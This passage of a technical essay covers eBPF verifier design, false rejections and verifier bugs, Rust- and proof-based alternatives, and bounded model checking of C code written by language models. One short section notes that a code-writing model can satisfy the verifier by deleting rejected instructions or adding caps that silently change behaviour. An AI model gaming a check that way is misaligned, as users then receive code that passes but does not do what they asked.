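- It does nothing undefined, such as dividing by zero.
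- It stays within the kernel's small, fixed-size stack, the memory for local variables and function calls.

An eBPF program can use the rest of the kernel only through a list of *helper functions*, and the verifier checks the arguments of each call. None of the six properties concerns whether the program does what it was meant to do. A firewall can have all six and still let every packet through, or drop every packet and cut the server off from its network.

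The properties the verifier checks are also less exact than a limit written in Cedar. According to *BeePL* (Priya, Besson and colleagues, 2025), eBPF developers share an understanding of what makes a program safe, but nobody has formalized or explicitly documented it. In practice, a program counts as safe if the installed version of the verifier accepts it.

The verifier guards against mistakes more than attacks. Linux once let ordinary users load eBPF programs, but Jia and colleagues explain that the kernel and the major distributions have moved away from this. One reason is that analysing a program's code cannot fully rule out attacks such as Spectre, which exploit the way processors execute instructions ahead of time. Loading a program now normally requires administrator rights, and an AI agent with those rights could damage the machine without using eBPF at all.

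### How the verifier examines a program

Developers usually write eBPF programs in C or Rust, and a compiler turns them into *bytecode*, a simple instruction set with eleven 64-bit registers, r0 to r10. The instructions do arithmetic, read and write memory, jump, and call helper functions. The following program, in simplified notation, looks up a packet's protocol number in a table of 16 one-byte entries:

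```
 1  r2 = start of packet
 2  r3 = end of packet
 3  r4 = r2 + 24
 4  if r4 > r3:  go to 9
 5  r5 = byte at r2 + 23      (r5: 0 to 255)
 6  if r5 > 15:  go to 9      (r5: 0 to 15)
 7  r6 = table + r5           (r6: 0 to 15 bytes into the table)
 8  r7 = byte at r6
 9  r0 = "let the packet through"
10  return r0
```

The verifier uses abstract interpretation, so it tracks ranges of possible values instead of processing an actual packet. At line 4 a packet could be long enough or too short, so the verifier saves the jump to line 9 for later and continues with line 5. On this path the packet has at least 24 bytes, so reading byte 23 (counting from 0) is safe. That byte can have any value from 0 to 255, but line 6 narrows the range to 0 to 15. Line 8 therefore reads from inside the table. Without line 6, the address could be up to 255 bytes past the start of the table, and the verifier would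 reject the program.

After reaching line 10, the verifier goes back to the two jumps it saved. Both lead to line 9, which it has already examined with other values in the registers. Lines 9 and 10 don't read any of the registers that differ, so the verifier doesn't need to check them again. It can also skip code if an earlier visit covered a wider range of values. For example, code that is safe whenever r5 is between 0 and 100 is also safe whenever r5 is between 10 and 20.

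*Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes what the verifier stores about the number in each register. The verifier keeps four intervals because the same bits can represent a signed or an unsigned number, and because some instructions use all 64 bits and others only the lower 32. It also keeps a pattern that marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown (x). For instance, the pattern 01x0 stands for 4 and 6. A pattern can express facts that an interval can't, such as that a number is even.

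The verifier updates these descriptions for each instruction. If a register holds a number from 2 to 6, adding 10 gives a number from 12 to 16. The verifier also uses each description to tighten the others, so the pattern 01x0 narrows the interval 2–6 to 4–6. A recent change to the kernel replaces the four intervals with two ranges that can wrap around past zero, but the method is otherwise the same.

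### Branches, loops and the limit of one million instructions

The number of paths through a program can double at every branch. A program with 20 independent branches has 2^20, or 1,048,576, paths. The verifier counts an instruction each time it examines it, and rejects the program if the count exceeds one million. Examining even one instruction per path would exceed that limit, although the program may be only about a hundred instructions long. But if the two paths from each branch rejoin with no difference that matters later, the verifier stops following the second path there. The count then grows with the number of branches, and 20 branches require only a few dozen examined instructions.

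Vishwanathan and colleagues tested the verifier on a bad case, a program in which each branch may add a different power of two to a running sum. Every path produces a different sum, so the verifier can't treat any two as equivalent. It examined 1,544 instructions with 8 branches and 393,224 with 16. With 18 branches, which give 262,144 paths, it reached its instruction limit and rejected the program. The published counts equal six times the number of paths plus eight, so with 20 branches the verifier would have to examine about 6.3 million instructions.

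The verifier follows ordinary loops one repetition at a time, tracking the range of values each register can hold. It accepted a three-instruction loop with 50,000 repetitions after examining 150,013 instructions. With 350,000 repetitions, it would have had to examine 1,050,013 instructions, which exceeds its limit, so it rejected the program. It also rejects loops that may never end. Programs can avoid the instruction limit by calling `bpf_loop`, a helper function that runs a given function repeatedly without the verifier having to follow each repetition.

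The limit guarantees that the verifier stops on every program. Exact checking can be too slow even for code without loops, so the verifier tracks ranges of possible values and does only a fixed amount of work. As a result, it rejects some safe programs.

### Safe programs that the verifier rejects

Jia and colleagues studied how false rejections affect developers by searching the history of three eBPF projects: the networking system Cilium, Meta's load balancer Katran, and Aya, a toolkit for writing eBPF programs in Rust. They found 72 changes that developers made because of the verifier and confirmed that the original program was safe in every case.

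| What the developers had to do | Cases |
|---|---|
| Split or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's limits | 27 |
| Make the compiler produce bytecode that the verifier could handle | 22 |
| Restructure code so that the verifier kept track of a value | 15 |
| Avoid a bug in the verifier | 9 |
| Rewrite a standard function | 1 |

The counts add up to 74, apparently because the researchers also included two cases reported by other projects.

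The compiler caused one such rejection in Cilium. The kernel's interface declares the address of a packet's data as a 32-bit number, although it stands for a pointer. The compiler copied it with a 32-bit instruction, which was correct by the rules of C, but the verifier then treated the copy as a plain number and rejected the program for using it as an address. Cilium's developers had to write this step in assembly language to stop the compiler from optimizing it. Many eBPF programs pass only at one optimization level, because the verifier relies on the bytecode patterns that the compiler produces at that level.

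The verifier's limits on complexity can affect a program's whole design. BMC speeds up Memcached, a widely used in-memory data store, by answering some requests inside the kernel. It needs two eBPF programs, one each for incoming and outgoing packets, but its developers had to split them into seven. The seven programs must save intermediate results for one another, which takes extra time. The developers also had to cap how much packet data BMC processes, because a loop over the whole packet exceeded the limit even though the loop checked every access. The limit has since risen.

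These changes show what false rejections look like, but not how common they are. The researchers searched for commits that mentioned verifier problems and didn't count programs that passed on the first attempt or that developers abandoned.

### Paths that no run can take

The verifier wastes some of its budget on paths that no actual run can follow. Vishwanathan and colleagues give the example of a register whose interval is 0 to 15 and whose bit pattern allows only 15. The program then tests whether the register is at most 10. This test always fails, but an older version of the verifier looked only at the interval, so it followed the path where the test succeeds and narrowed the interval to 0 to 10. Combining this with the bit pattern produced an interval from 15 to 10, which is empty. The verifier then reset the register to "any value" and continued along the path instead of abandoning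 it. It could then reject the program for something that happens only on this impossible path.

In one production incident, the verifier rejected valid Cilium programs when a machine restarted, and a whole cluster lost its network connections. Kernel developers spent more than three years fixing such cases one at a time.

Researchers had already used a tool called Agni to prove that the verifier's arithmetic and branch operations are sound, but the proof didn't reveal this problem. For a branch, soundness means that every value satisfying the condition stays within the new range. On an impossible path, no value satisfies the condition, so any range is sound, even a nonsensical one.

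The same theorem solves this problem, because if no number fits all the descriptions of a register after a branch, no run can take that branch and the verifier can skip it. Detecting this quickly is difficult. Suppose the interval is 7 to 9 and the pattern is x10x, which allows 4, 5, 12 and 13. No number fits both, but comparing only the smallest and largest values would miss this, since 7 to 9 lies between 4 and 13. Listing every number that fits a pattern is impractical because a 64-bit pattern can allow 2^64 of them.

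Vishwanathan and colleagues wrote a function, `tnum_step`, that jumps directly to the next number that fits a pattern. It needs a fixed number of operations for any pattern. The check first tests whether 7 fits. It doesn't, and the next number that fits is 12, which is above 9, so the path is impossible. To include all four intervals, the check divides the possible values into at most 12 blocks and tests each against the pattern. The researchers proved `tnum_step` correct with an SMT solver and in Lean, using Google's model Gemini 4 Argon to develop the Lean proofs. The function is now part of Linux.

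They tested the full check on programs that they had built to contain impossible paths:

- It detected all five of the past bugs they reproduced.
- The verifier accepted the programs with 18 branches and 350,000 repetitions after examining 10 instructions, because both the branches and the loop were on an impossible path.
- It also accepted five safe programs that it had previously rejected, each with an unsafe operation on an impossible path.

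The effect on existing software was much smaller. Across 5,563 configurations of programs from Cilium and the kernel's own tests, the verifier accepted and rejected the same ones as before. Verification took 1.48% longer on average, and the number of examined instructions rose by 0.004%. The number can rise because skipping a path sometimes leaves a narrower range in a saved state, which then covers fewer later visits. New acceptances were unlikely because Cilium's developers had already made their programs pass. The test does not measure how many rejections the new check would prevent in new code.

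### Programs written by language models

A model that writes eBPF programs can easily try again after a rejection. But the verifier's messages refer to bytecode, while the model, like a human developer, usually writes C. Jia and colleagues found that these messages rarely identify the cause in the source code. When the verifier rejects a safe program, there is no error in the source code to find.

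Kgent, which Yusheng Zheng and colleagues presented in 2024, combined GPT-4 with several feedback loops to write eBPF programs from requests in English. It used symbolic execution to check each program against conditions that a language model had derived from the request. Kgent produced correct programs for 80% of the requests in its test set, 2.67 times the rate for GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so current models may well do better.

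The program must be compared with the request because the verifier's feedback concerns only safety. A model can satisfy the verifier by deleting the rejected instruction or making the program return before reaching it. Smaller changes can also affect what a program does. BMC's cap on packet data got the program past the verifier, but BMC can't handle requests beyond the cap. If a model adds such a cap to fix a rejection, the verifier accepts the program, and only a separate test or specification can show that it now ignores some packets.

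### Errors in the verifier

A false acceptance can compromise the whole machine, whereas a false rejection wastes time. If the verifier computes a range that is too narrow, a program can pass and still reach memory outside the permitted area. Priya and colleagues describe several such flaws, including some in which the verifier allowed arithmetic on a pointer before the program had checked whether it was null, meaning that it pointed to nothing.

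Other flaws come from the difference between a 64-bit register and its lower 32 bits. In one, a program tests that a register isn't zero and then divides by its lower 32 bits. If the register holds 4,294,967,296 (2^32), it passes the test, but its lower 32 bits are all zero. Because of the test, the verifier wrongly accepted the division as safe.

Agni's proofs now cover the verifier's arithmetic and branch operations up to a preliminary version of Linux 7.1. They don't cover the rest of the verifier, such as how it decides when one saved state makes it unnecessary to examine another.

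In December 2026 Anthropic reported that a language model had found more than 100 bugs in the verifier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes the work, which tested several ways of using models to find *logic bugs*, places where software breaks a rule it should follow. The model found the verifier bugs using a method based on informal correctness proofs. Kernel developers had already patched the one that Anthropic's report described.

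On a benchmark of 21 known bugs in other software, Claude Mythos 5 found eight with this method when it had only the source code, and all 21 when the researchers also told it which rule the code was supposed to follow. The benchmark doesn't include the verifier, so it doesn't measure how many bugs the model missed there. The figure of more than 100 also doesn't separate bugs that let unsafe programs through from any that only make the verifier reject safe ones.

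### Replacing the verifier with a safer language

Developers can avoid false rejections by relying on a programming language's own rules. Jia and colleagues built Rex, a system in which developers write kernel programs in Rust, whose compiler rules out most memory errors. Rex forbids sections marked `unsafe`, where Rust programmers can normally turn off these protections. It also forbids a few features that are safe in ordinary Rust but could leave a kernel resource unreleased.

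Rex checks the remaining properties while the program runs. It stops a program that tries to read past the end of a packet, and a timer stops one that runs for too long. In both cases Rex releases any locks and other resources the program holds, then removes it from the kernel. Rex also removes any other programs that share data with the stopped one, since that data may be inconsistent. Rex doesn't limit the number of branches or the length of loops, but a program that passes the compiler can still fail when it runs. The timer can't interrupt programs that run in response to certain hardware signals, so Rex isn't meant for those.

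The Rex version of BMC has 326 lines, compared with 513 in the eBPF version, and did not have to be split into seven parts. On eight processor cores it handled 1.98 million requests per second, compared with 1.92 million for the original BMC and 365,000 for Memcached alone. The run-time checks added little overhead in this case, although acquiring and releasing a lock took 183 nanoseconds instead of 130.

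Rex removes the verifier from the trusted base, but adds the Rust compiler, which is larger. It also adds about 3,500 lines of Rust that connect programs to the kernel, 360 of them `unsafe`, and 2,200 lines of C in the kernel for loading and running programs. The kernel receives finished machine code and does not check it for safety, so its safety also depends on the right compiler having produced that code with the right settings. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic found several dozen type-safety problems in the Rust compiler, one of which let a program without any `unsafe` sections use memory it had already released.

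BeePL is a language that Priya and colleagues designed for eBPF, and proofs cover most of its compiler. A BeePL program can't do arithmetic on pointers, and its loops must be bounded. If a helper function may return a null pointer, the program must handle that case before using the result. The compiler adds checks for errors that depend on run-time values. For example, it turns a division into code that returns 0 if the divisor is 0 and divides otherwise, which would have prevented the error with the lower 32 bits.

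The BeePL compiler translates programs into C. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves a program's behaviour, then translates the C into eBPF bytecode. The BeePL project extended CompCert to produce this bytecode and proved the extension correct in Rocq, adding 33,635 lines. The proofs about BeePL itself, including the proof that its type system rules out the errors it should, were written by hand, so no proof checker has confirmed them. The code that reads BeePL programs and prints the result has no proof.

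BeePL thus takes much of the compiler out of the trusted base, and its designers also want to make the kernel's verifier unnecessary. But bytecode carries no evidence of which compiler produced it, so the kernel would have to either trust whoever claims to have used BeePL or keep running the verifier, which could still reject safe BeePL programs.

Priya and colleagues list ten past vulnerabilities that BeePL prevents. BeePL keeps developers who use it from making those errors by accident, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who writes bytecode directly and exploits a flaw in the verifier.

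### Supplying a proof when the verifier gives up

Many false rejections occur because the verifier describes each register separately. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give the example of a program that writes two pieces of data into an 800-byte buffer:

```
n = write the first piece at the start of the buffer (at most 800 bytes)
if n < 0:  return
write the second piece at position n (at most 800 - n bytes)
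```

The second piece always fits because it ends no later than position n + (800 − n) = 800. The verifier records that n and 800 − n are each between 0 and 800. It then adds the two maximums, concludes that the second write may reach position 1,600, and rejects the program.

An SMT solver could settle this at once, but solvers are too large and slow to run in the kernel. Two earlier systems, BCF and Proof-Carrying BPF, instead run the solver outside the kernel and have it supply a proof. When the verifier can't show that an access is safe, it writes down the conditions under which the access would go wrong. In simplified form, the formula for this program is

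0 ≤ n ≤ 800 and n + (800 − n) > 800

The solver produces a proof that no value of n satisfies the formula, and a small proof checker in the kernel confirms each step. For this program the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. The main step cancels n against −n, while 20 others handle conversions between 32 and 64 bits. BCF requests proofs while the verifier is running, whereas Proof-Carrying BPF has the compiler prepare them in advance. According to Cai and colleagues, such proofs have let the kernel load thousands of safe programs that the verifier used to reject.

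An error in the proof checker can make the kernel accept an unsafe program, but an error in the solver can't, because the proof would fail. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker, which has about 5,000 lines of C. Some of its rules for rewriting formulas were wrong, and it accepted the conclusions of some kinds of proof step without checking them. Other bugs made it access memory outside the permitted area. The team used such bugs to forge proofs that formulas had no solution when they actually had one. The checker accepted these proofs, which would let an unsafe program into the kernel.

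Keel is their replacement. They first wrote a checker in Lean and proved that it accepts a proof only if the formula has no solution. The kernel can't run Lean programs, so they also wrote a version in a restricted form of C, defined within Lean. They proved that this version accepts a proof only if the Lean checker does, makes no memory errors, releases all the memory it uses, and needs time and memory at most proportional to the size of its input. The last guarantee stops an attacker from freezing the kernel with a short proof that takes extremely long to check. If the checker runs out of memory or uses up its budget, it rejects the proof, which can cause a false rejection but not a false acceptance.

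In tests on 1,891 proofs, Keel accepted every proof that BCF's checker accepted, plus 16 valid proofs that BCF's checker had rejected. Keel rejected the forged proofs and was 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker overall.

With Keel, the kernel's safety no longer depends on someone having written the proof checker's 6,600 lines of C correctly. It still depends on the C compiler, the program that prints the C code from Lean, and the researchers' descriptions of C and of the kernel functions that Keel calls. The eBPF verifier also remains in the trusted base, because it decides which accesses need a proof and writes the formulas to be proved. If a bug makes the verifier accept an unsafe access without a proof, Keel never runs. If the verifier writes the wrong formula, Keel can correctly accept a proof that doesn't show the program is safe.

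## Generated C code checked up to a loop bound

The eBPF verifier can reject any program it can't analyze, because developers who want to run code in the kernel have to accept its limits. Ordinary C programs can allocate memory while they run and repeat loops as often as the input requires, so the same limits would exclude most useful software. *Bounded model checking* accepts such programs and covers every input, but follows each loop for at most k repetitions, where k is the *loop bound*. Edmund Clarke, Daniel Kroening and Flavio Lerda presented a bounded model checker for C in 2004. Researchers have since used similar tools on hundreds of thousands of C programs written by language models.

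### From a loop to a formula

The following function sets the first n entries of an array to zero. The array has eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, but nothing stops n from being larger:

```
void clear(int n) {
    int a[8];
    int i = 0;
    while (i < n) {
        a[i] = 0;
        i = i + 1;
    }
}
```

The ninth repetition writes to `a[8]`, just past the end of the array. A bounded model checker looks for such errors in four steps:

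1. It replaces the loop with k copies of its body, each of which runs only if the previous copy ran and i < n still holds.
2. It gives every new value of a variable its own name. Here i₀ is 0, the first copy computes i₁ = i₀ + 1, the second computes i₂ = i₁ + 1, and so on.
3. For each array access, it writes down when the access would go wrong, in this case when the index is above 7. (The index can't be negative here.)
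4. It asks an SMT solver for an input that makes at least one access go wrong.

With k = 9, the formula is

i₀ = 0 ∧ i₁ = i₀ + 1 ∧ … ∧ i₈ = i₇ + 1 ∧ [(i₀ < n ∧ i₀ > 7) ∨ … ∨ (i₈ < n ∧ i₈ > 7)]

The solver finds n = 9, for which i₈ is 8 and the last pair of conditions holds. With k = 8, the formula stops at i₇. The values i₀ to i₇ are 0 to 7, none of which is above 7, so the formula has no solution and the function passes.

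The pass at bound eight proves that the function is safe for every n up to 8. For larger n, it proves only that the first eight repetitions are safe. Raising the bound takes much more computation when loops are nested, because at bound k, each of the k copies of the outer loop contains k copies of the inner one. With three nested loops and k = 100, the innermost body appears a million times.

### When a bounded check covers every run

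A checker can test whether its bound is large enough by adding an *unwinding assertion* after the last copy of the loop body. The assertion holds only if the loop has finished, so the solver also looks for an input on which the loop would continue. For `clear` with k = 8, the solver finds n = 9, and the tool reports that the bound is too small instead of passing the function.

Suppose a developer fixes the function by adding this line before the loop:

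```
if (n > 8)  n = 8;
```

After eight copies of the loop body, i is 8 and n is at most 8, so no input makes the loop continue. The unwinding assertion holds, and every access in the eight copies is valid. The bounded check has therefore covered every possible run, and its result is as strong as an unbounded proof.

Some loops are meant to run forever, such as this one, which stores sensor readings and starts again at the beginning when the array is full:

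```
int a[8];
int i = 0;
while (1) {
    a[i] = read_sensor();
    i = i + 1;
    if (i == 8)  i = 0;
}
```

No k can satisfy the unwinding assertion here, but *k-induction* can prove the loop safe with two checks. The *base case* is an ordinary bounded check of the first k repetitions. In the *inductive step*, the solver looks for a sequence of k error-free repetitions, starting from any values, followed by one with an error. If both checks find nothing, the program has no error. A first error would have to come after the first k repetitions, and the k repetitions before it, together with the one containing the error, would form the sequence that the solver failed to find.

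For this loop, k = 1 is enough. If one repetition writes to a valid entry, i is between 0 and 7. The next i is then between 1 and 7, or 0 if the program has just reset it, so the next write is valid too.

If the array has nine entries, one more than the loop uses, the program is still safe, but the inductive step fails with k = 1. The solver can start from i = 8, which is now a valid index. The program then adds 1, doesn't reset i at 9, and writes past the end of the array. No real run starts a repetition with i = 8, but the inductive step doesn't account for how the program reached its starting values. With k = 2, an error-free repetition must come before the one that starts with i = 8. The earlier repetition would have to start with i = 7, but the program would then have reset i to 0, so no such sequence exists and the proof succeeds.

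Raising k doesn't always exclude the unreachable starting values. A person or a language model can then propose an invariant, such as "i is at most 7 at the start of each repetition". Once the checker has proved the invariant, it can ignore all states that violate it. Because of Rice's theorem, no procedure can find a suitable invariant for every safe program.

### Error rates in model-written C

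*The FormAI Dataset* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study of this kind. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote 112,000 C programs for tasks ranging from string manipulation to table games and encryption. The researchers checked the programs with ESBMC, a bounded model checker, and found at least one vulnerability in 51.24% of them. They set the search depth in advance to suit their computing power, so the remaining programs could still contain errors beyond that depth.

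These rates depend on what counts as an error. One of the examples is a program that reads two numbers and prints their sum. ESBMC rejects it because the addition can overflow. An overflow matters much less in a classroom exercise than in a program that calculates how much memory to reserve.

Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024), in *How secure is AI-generated Code*, extended the dataset to 331,000 programs from nine models and found that at least 62.07% were vulnerable. They switched ESBMC to an unbounded setting because the bounded check might have missed errors in the first dataset. But the models changed too, so the higher rate doesn't show how many errors the bounded check had missed. They also report that GPT-4 failed to prevent overflow in the addition program even when they asked it to. However, the test they print as evidence would detect every overflow if the program ran it before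 adding the numbers.

The survey *ESBMC* (2026) reports that the defects in the FormAI programs, such as buffer overflows and misused pointers, resemble those in human-written code. It also reports that error rates vary substantially between models, whereas Tihanyi and colleagues had called the differences in their larger dataset minor.

In the more recent *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave seven models 500 security-critical prompts each and found a vulnerability in 55.8% of the 3,500 resulting code samples. The rate ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o, both now well behind the best available models. The SMT solver Z3 supplied concrete values demonstrating the error for 1,055 findings, which cover at most 30% of the samples. The other findings have weaker support. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, and the study used the company's own analysis software.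 Their prompts targeted five classes of security weakness, so the rate isn't comparable with FormAI's, which came from neutral prompts.

### Viverra: programs with checked comments

These studies checked for general errors such as overflows, which are the same for every program. Checking that a program sorts its input or finds the shortest path requires a specification for that task. Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026), in *VIVERRA*, had a language model write both the program and its specification. Viverra, their system, starts from a task description in English and proceeds as follows:

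1. The model lists properties that the program should have, such as "after all passes, the array is in ascending order".
2. It writes the program in C. The prompt forbids recursion, memory allocation at run time and floating-point numbers, and requires every loop to have a fixed upper limit.
3. It turns the properties into *assertions*, conditions that must be true when the program reaches a given line. Most are preconditions at the start of a function or postconditions just before it returns. The prompt rules out trivial assertions and any other change to the code.
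4. It lowers the program's limits, such as the maximum number of items, until no loop can repeat more than k times.
5. Several bounded model checkers test the assertions one at a time.
6. The model translates the confirmed assertions into plain English and adds them to the original program as comments.

Viverra checks the assertions inside a function before those that follow a call to it. It first tests each assertion on its own. If this fails, it tries again on the assumption that all the earlier assertions hold, which makes the checker ignore any run that violates one of them. Each assertion gets one of four verdicts:

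- *Verified*: the assertion holds in every run within the bound.
- *Conditionally verified*: it holds in every run within the bound that satisfies the listed assumptions.
- *Falsified*: the checker found a counterexample, even with the assumptions.
- *Unknown*: the checker ran out of time.

A conditional verdict does not cover runs in which an assumption is false, so Viverra traces each such verdict back to the unverified assertions it depends on and lists them in the comment.

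Wu and colleagues tested Viverra on 17 tasks, including bubble sort, Sudoku, Connect Four, a maze solver and a filter for log files. They used GPT-5.1 with k = 5 and a limit of 60 seconds per assertion. The model wrote 514 assertions in total:

| Verdict | Assertions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 474 | 92.2% |
| Conditionally verified | 5 | 1.0% |
| Falsified or unknown | 35 | 6.8% |

The published results count falsified assertions and timeouts together, for a total of 35. Of these, 14 came from a program that adds numbers in different bases, and the checker falsified all 14, so at most 21 assertions timed out, or 4.1% of all assertions. The 14 counterexamples were false alarms, because the checker approximated some operations too loosely. Timeouts were more likely for assertions about a whole data structure, such as the rule that no digit repeats in any row, column or block of a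 Sudoku board. Checking took an average of about five minutes per program, but almost 35 minutes for Sudoku.

The loop bound makes the share of verified assertions look less impressive. All 85 assertions about tic-tac-toe passed, but if the game loop repeats at most five times, the players make at most five moves. The second player makes only two of them and can't win, and a draw would take nine. In Connect Four, neither player can place four pieces in five moves, so the checker never examines a game that someone wins. The assertions may also be true of complete games, but the check doesn't establish this.

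Viverra's reduced programs satisfy the unwinding assertion, so the check covers all their runs. The comments appear in the original program, which allows longer runs that the check doesn't cover, though each comment states the bound. A language model reduces the program, so even the bounded result applies to the original only if the model changed nothing else.

The researchers also tested whether the comments help people understand the code. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions, each about one verified assertion, and collected 400 answers from crowd workers with a background in information technology. Workers who saw the comments were more accurate on eight of the ten questions. On a question about the order in which a program prints its results, accuracy rose from 40% to 100%. But every question was about a fact stated in the comments, so workers who saw them could often read the answer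 directly. The study didn't test whether the comments help people find errors, or whether unverified comments would have worked just as well.

### Asking the user what the code should do

A wrong program can pass Viverra's check if the model misread the task and wrote assertions based on that misreading. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 400 bugs in Python programs by DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Just over 80% were visible in an English description of what the code did. Nearly half of these arose because the prompt left something open, such as whether to report an error or return a default value. A checker can't determine which behavior is right in these cases, because only the user knows what they wanted.

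The system translates the program into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, so that the description matches the code. A language model compares this description with the prompt and generates questions for the user about possible mismatches. The user's answers guide the repair. CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs on which Python code violates its assertions, then checks the properties the user has approved. It sends any counterexample back to the model.

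The share of programs that passed the benchmarks' tests rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and benchmark. But the "user" in these experiments was a language model with access to the correct solution. In the human study, eight participants, half of them with little programming experience, worked on eight tasks, each using the new system on two and three older methods on the others. Their pass rate with the new system was between the simulated users' rates with the two models tested, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4. Participants rated the new system highest for finding problems and for confidence in the code, although it slowed them down on short tasks.

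These results are encouraging for people who can't read code, but they come from only 16 attempts, so one more success would raise the pass rate by about six percentage points. The researchers measured the effect of removing two other parts of the system, but not of removing CrossHair, so the bounded check's contribution is unknown.

### The write, check and repair loop

A counterexample includes the input that causes the error and the line where it occurs, which a model can use to try to repair the program and resubmit it. Tihanyi and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3.5 repaired errors efficiently when given ESBMC's output, but had difficulty finding them when only instructed to write secure code. Counterexamples don't always help, as the Iago experiment with compiler optimizations showed.

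The bound affects what code the repair process produces. Suppose a checker with k = 9 reports to a model that `clear` fails for n = 9. The model could enlarge the array to nine entries. The function would then pass, and the repair process would end with the error moved to the loop's tenth repetition. With the unwinding assertion, the checker would reject this repair, because the loop continues after nine repetitions when n is 10. It would accept the version that limits n to 8.

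*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many rounds such a loop takes. In their model, a program must pass four stages in order: writing the code, compiling it, finding the loop invariants and solving the final formula. Each try at a stage succeeds with the same probability δ, independently of earlier tries. If a try fails, the system repeats that stage.

Let E be the expected number of tries at one stage. The system always makes one try, and with probability 1 − δ it fails and is back where it started. Therefore

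E = 1 + (1 − δ)E, which gives E = 1/δ.

The four stages together take 4/δ tries on average, which is about 13.3 for δ = 0.3, 8 for δ = 0.5, and 5 for δ = 0.8.

A time limit has to allow for unlucky runs as well. The loop is still unfinished after m tries if at most three of them succeeded. For δ = 0.5, the probability of this is

(1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 + m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6) / 2^m

After 16 tries, the probability is about 1.1%. Dantas and colleagues claim that it never exceeds a constant times (1 − δ)^m, which here would be a constant divided by 2^m. That can't be right, because when the actual probability is written as a fraction over 2^m, its numerator grows without limit as m increases. The probability still falls quickly, but a time limit based on their formula could stop more runs than intended.

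They tested the theory with 90,000 simulated runs, which together took about a tenth of a second. The runs used no language model or checker, only random numbers drawn from the distribution that the theory assumes, so the close agreement confirms the arithmetic but not that real systems behave this way. They acknowledge that a constant δ is an assumption and leave tests with real models to future work.

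One reason to doubt the assumption is that success rates differ between stages. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), models added specifications to existing code for VeriFast, a verifier that doesn't use a loop bound. They preserved the source code's behaviour in 91.0% of cases, but only 31.4% of the functions passed verification. If three stages succeeded 91% of the time and the fourth 31.4%, the loop would take about 6.5 tries on average, compared with 5.3 if all four stages had the average success rate.

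Failures can also undo earlier progress. When the final check finds a counterexample, the model has to change the code, which must then compile again and may need new invariants. In the extreme case, every failure sends the program back to the first stage, and the loop ends only after four successes in a row. For δ = 0.5, this takes 30 tries on average instead of 8.

The largest errors are likely to come from differences between tasks. If δ is 0.9 for half of all tasks and 0.1 for the other half, the average δ of 0.5 gives an estimate of 8 tries, but the true average is about 22 because the hard tasks take 40 each. If a model keeps making the same mistake on a task, δ is zero for that task and the loop never finishes. A few such tasks make the expected number of tries infinite, so a real system needs a limit on the number of rounds and a way to hand over the programs that reach it.

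## Unrestricted programs that come with a proof

A bounded check doesn't cover runs that exceed the loop bound. A formal proof that a program meets its specification can cover runs of any length, and the program can be in any Turing-complete language. A developer or a language model has to find the proof and submit it with the program to a proof checker, which accepts or rejects the pair.

This is compatible with Rice's theorem because the proof checker is given a proof and doesn't have to decide from the program alone whether it is correct. The checker compares each step of the finite proof with the rules of the logic, so it always stops. Checking is usually far quicker than finding the proof, though a single step can contain a long computation, as in the Coq proof about five-state Busy Beaver machines.

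The simplest way to find a proof is to go through all possible texts in order of length and run the proof checker on each. If a proof exists, this search finds it. If the program violates its specification, there is no proof and the search never ends. The search can also run forever on a correct program, such as the 748-state machine described earlier, if the proof may use only ZF's axioms. Requiring the program to come with a proof gives a checker that is sound and always stops, but it falsely rejects a correct program whenever nobody has found a proof for it.

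No algorithm can calculate when to abandon the search for a proof. Every program that stops has a proof that it stops, because a complete record of its run is a proof. Suppose an algorithm could compute, from the text of any program, a maximum length for the shortest proof that it stops, if such a proof exists. We could then check every text up to that length, and if none was a proof, we would know that the program never stops. This would solve the halting problem, so the algorithm can't exist.

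In practice, people and language models start from an idea of why the program works, and the tool's error messages show them which step failed. The finished proof can be too long for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports on Levent Alpöge's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The organisation that develops Lean ran the proof through Lean's checker and declared "full confidence" in it a day after the announcement. Lean's *kernel*, the part that checks the steps, is small, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to occur in the others too.

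### A loop invariant covers every repetition

Dafny is a programming language in which developers write the specification next to the code. This function adds up the numbers from 1 to n:

```
method Sum(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  s := 0;
  var i: nat := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n
    invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
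}
```

The type `nat` stands for whole numbers of any size, from zero up. The `ensures` line is the specification, and the two `invariant` lines are notes for the checker that have no effect when the program runs. A *loop invariant* is a condition that holds before the first repetition and again after each one. The proof has three parts:

- **Start.** Before the loop, i and s are both 0. Both conditions hold, since 0 ≤ n and 0 = 0 × 1 / 2.
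- **Repetition.** Suppose both conditions hold and i < n, so the loop continues. Adding 1 to i leaves it at most n. The new sum is i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1), which equals (i + 1)(i + 2)/2. This is the second condition for the new value of i.
- **End.** The loop ends when i < n is false. Since i ≤ n also holds, i equals n, and s is n(n + 1)/2.

The middle part is a proof by induction. It does one calculation with i left unknown, so the result applies to every repetition. A bounded check with k = 5 would cover only values of n up to 5, and no amount of testing could cover every value of n.

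So far the proof shows that the result is right if the loop ends. To show that it does end, we need a whole number that falls with every repetition and can't go below zero, such as n − i here.

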